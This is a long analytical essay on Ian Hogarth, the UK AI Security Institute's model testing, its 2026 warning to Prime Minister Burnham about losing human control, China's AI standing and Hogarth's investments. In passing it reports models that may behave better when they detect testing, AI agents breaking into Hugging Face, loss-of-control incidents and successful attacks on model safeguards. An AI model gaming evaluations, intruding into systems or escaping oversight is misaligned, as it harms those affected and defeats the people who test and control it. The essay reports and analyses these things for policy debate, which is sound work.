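The Institute has found weaknesses in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested. Safeguards vary widely between models but have improved, according to Computer Weekly's account of the Institute's trends report. The Institute also measures what models can do without safeguards. It found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network much faster than the 20 hours a skilled hacker would usually need. Kahn notes that few other organisations can run such tests because few maintain several simulated networks.

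At least ten other countries, including Kenya and Canada, have copied the idea and set up similar bodies. Several of these bodies use Inspect, the Institute's free software for testing models, as do independent evaluators in the United States.

The Star reports that the Institute's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained, while the Institute advertises "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. Both could be true if companies discuss their general methods but withhold the details. Those details matter because a model might detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual, a possibility the Institute is studying. A good result from testing a finished model would then be weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, and the testers would want to know what the training had rewarded.

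The Institute has also changed what it measures. When Sunak launched it, his government said it would examine every kind of risk, from bias and misinformation to the loss of human control. When Keir Starmer's government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025, it said the Institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and it added a team on criminal misuse. Hogarth welcomed the change. "The Institute's focus from the start has been on security," he said in a statement that Raywood quoted. He described the new team and closer ties with the national security agencies as the next stage.

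That account slightly simplifies the original remit, but it fairly reflects what Hogarth himself had worried about. His 2023 essay was about catastrophe, and the renamed Institute still works on alignment, on controlling misaligned systems and on whether models can copy themselves or do AI research unaided. It also still studies how AI can influence people's views. When it was renamed, the Institute mostly dropped topics that other critics of AI cared about more than Hogarth did.

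### From a warning to a decision

Informing companies seems to work reasonably well. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models to find their weaknesses, says companies try to fix what the team finds and report back. Outsiders can't verify much of this, because the Institute shares a lot of its research only with certain companies and government agencies.

There is now good evidence that ministers listen too. On 29 November 2026 the Institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), sent their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. Burnham, prime minister since July, read parts of it to a committee of MPs the next day, and his office published it that afternoon. The directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development, though how far it would go was highly uncertain.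 They also believed, with great uncertainty, that unless something changed, AI's abilities might grow faster than people's means of supervising and controlling it. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes another passage, in which they found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

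Hogarth did not sign the letter, but its argument is a more careful version of the one he made in April 2023, that capabilities are outrunning alignment. This time officials were making it to a prime minister, after three years of testing. Burnham went slightly further than the passages he quoted, adding that the prospect of AI improving itself without people "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to the transcript that the MP Liam Byrne (2026) published as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

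The Institute's greatest weakness is that it has no regulatory power, so it can't stop a release or order a company to fix anything. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government planned to give it binding functions. The reply, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), offered no such plan and said that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. That approach is poorly suited to a model that causes harm before anyone has bought it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In September, Onwurah asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still enough after that incident.

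By then several people were questioning the Institute's purpose. Kahn argued in August that it deserved far more scrutiny, and asked whether it was reducing the risks of AI or adding new ones. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in September that testing was not enough and that countries had to harden their defences, as Stan (2026) reports in *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*. In October Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, published in the parliamentary magazine The House, whether the Institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. She wrote that it kept Britain in touch with American and Chinese developments but was treading "a delicate path".

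Companies give the Institute access partly because it can't punish them for what it finds. If Parliament made it a regulator, some of them might show it only what the law required. One way to avoid this is to keep the Institute as a tester and give another body the power to act. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the Institute to rely less on early access. They suggest that it help private British firms become trusted testers and research verification, meaning ways to check what AI developers are doing.

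Ministers have moved towards legislation without committing to much. In October Narayan said, "We will legislate wherever necessary" (Woollacott, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, 2026). At the end of November Burnham set out four principles: human control, transparency, independent verification, and AI that serves the public good. The verifiers might work inside the labs. But in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the government asks companies to be transparent and offers them the Institute's help without requiring them to accept it.

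### What became of the 2023 proposals

Hogarth wanted governments to control who could build the most powerful systems, and the US government has started to control who gets access to them. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that by July 2026 the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In October the administration's AI task force said that developers had to report security incidents. European and Californian laws also place duties on the largest developers.

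| What Hogarth asked for in April 2023 | What governments had done by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Regulate access to the most advanced chips | The US restricts sales to China. No government limits how many chips its own labs may use. |
| Question lab leaders under oath, with independent experts present | Sam Altman testified under oath to a US Senate panel in May 2023, beside a prominent critic of the industry. Such hearings have not become routine. |
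| Put narrowly useful AI through something like drug trials | The EU passed rules for high-risk uses in 2024. Britain leaves most AI to existing regulators. |
| Set much stricter rules for God-like AI, with the option of a halt | EU law requires makers of the most capable models to assess severe risks, and California requires large developers to publish safety plans. The US has restricted who may use some models. No government has halted their development. |
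| Confine God-like AI to one secure international facility and ban it elsewhere | Nothing comparable exists. Britain hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during its G20 presidency in 2027. |
| Have the leading labs coordinate more closely or merge | No government has required either. |

Governments have mostly chosen measures to find out what the models can do, what went wrong and how the companies plan to cope. They have done almost nothing to limit how fast labs develop the models, although limiting this was the point of Hogarth's essay. American control over access could even make the race between states worse, because it treats the models as national assets without limiting their development.

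### Did he give up on slowing the race?

Hogarth's move can easily be seen as a retreat. In April 2023 he wanted to ban companies from building God-like AI, and two months later he took charge of a team that could only examine what they built. Companies often publish the Institute's findings in the technical reports for their new models, so its work might reassure customers and help the models sell. The labs have kept racing, so if the aim was to slow them down, three and a half years of testing have not done so.

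A kinder reading is that Hogarth built something any slowdown would need. If governments agreed to limit how capable models could become, or how quickly AI could improve itself, someone outside the labs would have to measure those things and notice cheating. Amodei's plan for pacing the frontier and Burnham's principle of independent verification both depend on outside evaluators. Even Hogarth's hearings under oath would need cross-examiners who had worked with the models. Before 2023 governments employed very few such people, and the labs could outbid them for every new one.

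The second reading better fits what the Institute has become, and the letter to Burnham is the best evidence for it. A prime minister called for international guardrails the day after his testers told him that control might fail. But the same expertise is just as useful to a government that wants AI developed quickly and made a bit safer along the way. The Institute makes a slowdown more feasible, but ministers, above all American and Chinese ones, would have to choose it.

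Hogarth's public statements as chair are weak evidence of what he intended, because he would probably have said the same things whether or not he still hoped to slow the race. In his statement on the renaming and his interview with the New York Times, he talked about security and the role of government, not about stopping the labs. But the chair of a public body can't easily campaign for a policy that ministers have not adopted, and if he had publicly demanded a halt, the companies might have stopped sharing their models. The sale of his shares is slightly better evidence, because it cost him a great deal. It shows how much he wanted the government to do this work, but not whether he still hoped to slow the race, since he had to sell them to take the job either way.

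## 2023 to 2026: China, and the case for a stronger Britain and Europe

The usual objection to slowing the American labs is that China would then win the race. Hogarth often heard this from American and European researchers, who feared that a Chinese AGI might not share Western values. In his April 2023 essay, he replied that he expected China to compete hard in using AI for its economy and its army. But he thought the Communist Party was unlikely to let a Chinese company build an AGI that could become more powerful than Xi Jinping, because the party has a history of reining in people and companies that threaten what it regards as stability. He added that American and allied sanctions on advanced chips left China in no position to race ahead of DeepMind or OpenAI.

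Either the Party's caution or the shortage of chips would be enough to keep China from winning, so a critic has to rebut both arguments. The Party's caution is the better argument for a slowdown, because if the Party won't permit AGI, American labs can take their time. A shortage of chips only delays China, and a long enough American pause would let it catch up.

### Would the Party allow it?

Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society who worked in China for most of the past 20 years, offers some of the best recent evidence for Hogarth's view of the Party. In *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast from mid-2026, he says that Chinese regulators have checked more than 700 models before release and that only one or two Chinese labs pursue AGI the way American labs do. The government mostly wants ordinary industries to adopt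 AI that is good enough. When Washington offered to sell China Nvidia's H200 chips, which Graylin thinks are about twice as good as Huawei's, Beijing declined to protect its own chipmakers. Graylin argues that a country racing to AGI would have bought them. He may be right, but a government that expected a long contest and feared that Washington would cut it off again might also have refused.

Graylin's account of DeepSeek is less helpful to Hogarth. He says the Chinese government neither knew nor cared about DeepSeek, then a lab of about 100 people, until its models became famous. By his account, officials first rebuked the company for giving away something so good, then relented when the rest of the world liked it. A government can't forbid a project it doesn't know about, and if it only checks a model before release, a dangerous AGI would already exist by then because training would be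 finished.

The Chinese state might also build AGI itself. *Wuhan's AI Development*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Huawei and a Peking University consortium are putting AI into Wuhan's businesses and daily life. The AI starts with values the Party has chosen and learns from its surroundings, and its builders hope it will develop into AGI. Hogarth's argument was about a company that might escape the Party's control, so it has little bearing on a state project that the Party expects to control.

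The Party could be wrong to expect that, since nobody has solved alignment. According to OODA Loop's *China's AI balancing act*, the physicist Max Tegmark thinks AGI could loosen the Party's hold on the country and calls the contest between America and China a "suicide race". But his warning will restrain China only if its leaders believe it. *The AGI race between the US and China doesn't exist*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes a position close to Hogarth's, but one commenter replied that if America stopped, China would say "thanks, we'll go ahead without you". Hogarth's claim is plausible for a rogue company but much weaker for the Chinese state.

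### How far behind is China?

In July 2026 Hogarth's AI Security Institute published evidence that bears on his claim about chips. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. It gives results for two open-weight models, both Chinese: GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Researchers tested them on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and on a long simulated attack on a company's network. They then found the closed model with the most similar result and counted the months between the two releases.

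| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Gap between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Network attack | None (it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5) | More than 7 months |

The Institute puts the overall gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. DeepSeek's result on the network attack falls outside that range. The Institute's tests covered only hacking. CAISI, its American counterpart, estimated that DeepSeek V4 was eight months behind in overall ability, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The gap could widen again. In April 2026 Anthropic's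 Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the Institute had recorded, and its researchers don't know whether open-weight models will repeat them.

Hogarth was right that China would not race ahead, at least by 2026, but he did not suggest that it would stay so close. CAISI judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and reported that the company's revenue in 2025 was only $105 million.

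It is hard to tell how much of the remaining gap is due to the sanctions. Graylin says they helped Chinese chipmakers, because Beijing responded with funding and made data centres buy some of their chips from domestic suppliers. He describes a Chinese food-delivery company that trained a very large model entirely on 50,000 Huawei chips. The controls are also evaded, and American prosecutors have charged several people with smuggling restricted Nvidia chips to China. But the smuggling suggests that the controls do hurt, because buyers would have no reason to smuggle chips they could buy openly.

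Chinese models have spread widely, including in America. Graylin says developers have made about 200,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen. In October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said his company relied heavily on Qwen. Their low price is one attraction. The Institute estimated that a long run of its network attack cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with Claude Opus.

Hogarth's paragraph on China was about who would reach AGI first and left out the harm that a slightly older model can do. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks that SaferAI, a non-profit, gave it. Z.ai can't recall the copies that people have downloaded, and America's lead doesn't make them safer.

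### Hurry or negotiate?

A gap of a few months between American and Chinese labs can be used to argue for opposite policies. People who want to hurry can argue that a single pause could lose America its lead. If only American labs observed a six-month pause like the one Hogarth backed in 2023, it would use up most or all of a lead of 4 to 7 months, unless Chinese labs depend so heavily on American advances that they slowed down too. People who want to negotiate can argue that America can't get far enough ahead to set the rules alone, and that China's models are dangerous enough to give it its own reason to want rules.

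The disagreement depends on how much a lead of a few months matters. If AI starts to improve itself very quickly, the first country to reach that point might keep its lead permanently. Graylin doubts this, because even a brilliant AI would need data and physical experiments to discover anything new, and experiments take time. He calls the race a false narrative, since two countries are racing only if they have the same goal. He would rather have hotlines for AI emergencies, an exchange of information about security flaws, and a Cern for AI. Hogarth wanted a Cern to remove the profit motive, whereas Graylin mainly wants to stop about a hundred labs from duplicating one another's work.

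Graylin is more convincing about what Beijing wants now than about what it would do if AGI looked close and America had stopped. But the two governments can hold talks without settling that question. Trump and Xi discussed safety guardrails in Beijing in May 2026, and neither government wants terrorists to have these models.

American security experts seem less determined to win the AI race whatever the risk than is usually assumed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) surveyed current and former officials and other specialists, and 61% put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level at which they would stop pushing for American leadership. About 40% saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing ten million people or more by 2050. The survey closed before the loss-of-control incidents of summer 2026. It received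 funding from the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter that Hogarth signed. Experts who fear a catastrophe may also still prefer an American lead to a Chinese one. Even so, the answers weaken the claim that national security obviously requires speed.

### Hogarth's investments in Europe

As an investor, Hogarth has been trying to make Europe more competitive. In 2021 he launched Plural, a venture capital firm whose partners have all founded or run start-ups and whose stated ambition is "GDP-level impact on Europe". It raised €260 million for its first fund in 2022 and €500 million for its second in 2024. *Plural raises €1bn to back Europe's frontier technology founders* (Young, 2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 the firm announced another €1 billion for energy, AI infrastructure, defence and health.

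Its best-known defence investment is Helsing, a German company that makes military AI, in which Hogarth also had a personal stake in 2023. Butcher (2026), in *Plural confirms the rumours of a new €1bn fund*, also lists Hypersonica, a German-British start-up developing missiles that can strike deep inside enemy territory. It has also invested in computing companies such as OLIX and Oriole, and in Proxima Fusion, which wants to build fusion power plants.

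Hogarth made his own case for this kind of investing in a Financial Times essay in November 2024, which he later published uncut. In *How can Europe build its first trillion dollar start-up?*, Hogarth (2024) wrote that the US had 33 technology companies worth more than $100 billion and Europe had four. He blamed the gap mainly on a shortage of "audacious capital", meaning investors willing to fund very risky ideas for many years, and less on regulation. He argued that experienced founders were the most likely source of such money, but only 8% of partners at Europe's leading venture funds had been founders or chief executives, compared with more than 60% in Silicon Valley. His model was Daniel Ek of Spotify, whose investment company put €100 million into Helsing in 2021 when nobody else would. Helsing raised more than $830 million over the next three years.

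He also wanted Europeans to stop selling their best companies to Americans, and his main example was again DeepMind. In 2023 he had written that DeepMind "fired the starting gun on the race towards God-like AI". In a 2024 essay he asked how Europe had lost its lead in that race, and wished that a European investor had paid for DeepMind to stay independent. By then he had chaired the government's AI safety body for 17 months, but he didn't mention alignment or catastrophe in the essay. The omission is notable, even in an article about European start-ups, because he was lamenting the loss of a race he had called dangerous.

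An independent DeepMind might have made the race worse. Google had its own AI researchers and would probably have kept developing AI, so there would have been one more competitor, and more competitors usually raise the risk. But Hogarth quotes a 2015 email in which Sam Altman told Elon Musk that it would be good for "someone other than Google" to build AI first. If Google's ownership of DeepMind frightened them, the sale helped to create OpenAI. Musk's later emails suggest he feared DeepMind itself, so he might have wanted a rival anyway.

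The best defence of Plural's investments is that companies making chips, power plants or missiles are not AGI labs. Hogarth promised in 2023 to stop funding companies that add to the race, and these investments arguably keep that promise. Such companies can also give their countries international influence. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so the United States needed Dutch help to keep those machines out of China. Britain would benefit from similar influence. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warns that nobody knows on what terms Britain will have access to the AI that a few American and Chinese companies are building.

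This defence is weakest for AI hardware, because Hogarth wanted governments to control the race through access to chips. A successful European chipmaker would have a strong incentive to sell to the labs, and each new supplier makes that control harder. Fusion could eventually power the labs' data centres as well.

Military AI brings a different problem, because a defensive policy can help to start the arms race its supporters fear. Hogarth wrote in 2023 that states were adding to the AI race, and described a simulated dogfight in which an AI using algorithms from DeepMind and OpenAI research beat an experienced American pilot. Europe has good reasons to defend itself, and Helsing may help to deter an attack. But rivals will respond to the weapons whatever the motive for building them.

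### Investor and public official

Hogarth's two jobs also create a conflict of interest that selling his Anthropic shares did not remove. The terms the government announced in 2023 did not mention defence or chips. As chair of the Institute, Hogarth is well placed to learn early what new models can do, and Plural invests in businesses whose prospects depend partly on that. Public money also matters to the fund. Another Plural partner, Pierre-Dimitri Gore-Coty, told Butcher that every euro a government commits to a company like Helsing can attract several times as much private capital.

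There is no public sign that Hogarth has used his post to help these companies, and the Institute neither buys weapons nor regulates anyone. People who know enough about AI to chair such a body have often invested in it, so a strict ban on such investments would have left few candidates. The normal remedy is to declare an interest and stay out of decisions that affect it. This works well for a contract with one company but less well for a general judgement about how dangerous AI is, because a warning about AI-assisted attacks could raise demand for defence technology across the portfolio.

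### Britain as a broker

Hogarth's AI patriotism would give smaller countries a say in international decisions. Britain will soon find out how much of a say it has, when it chairs the G20, a group of large economies that includes both the US and China, in 2027. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham has offered Britain as an honest broker for a global agreement. His proposed Manchester Compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (EconoTimes, 2026). None of these measures would directly limit how fast anyone develops AI.

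The idea of a British go-between predates Burnham's government. Singer (2024), in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, called AI safety one of the few openings for cooperation between London and Beijing. The G20 is also a reasonable place to try. Turobov (2025) analysed 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found no language of competition, race or rivalry in their passages on AI governance. But diplomats can easily agree on friendly wording when it doesn't commit their governments to anything.

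Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), published in December by the London foreign-policy institute, recommends using the presidency to secure global guardrails against losing control of AI. It adds that Britain needs the support of the US and China, which will be difficult to secure. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable as obstacles. Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that ministers have also struggled to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government has put an international agreement ahead of its own AI law. Britain will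 therefore be asking other countries to accept safeguards that it has not yet imposed at home.

If the two powers refuse, Britain could start with other countries. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) favours such cooperation, which is close to what Hogarth hoped for in 2018. A coalition of middle powers could share testing and bargain together for access, but it couldn't slow labs in California or Beijing. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress on global rules may be possible only after a crisis, much as Hogarth predicted in 2023.

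Britain's best qualification as a broker is the Institute, whose researchers can tell both sides what their models can do. But the Chinese government knows that they can test the leading American models only with the consent of companies that answer to the US government. European chips and fusion reactors won't remove the need for that consent by 2027.
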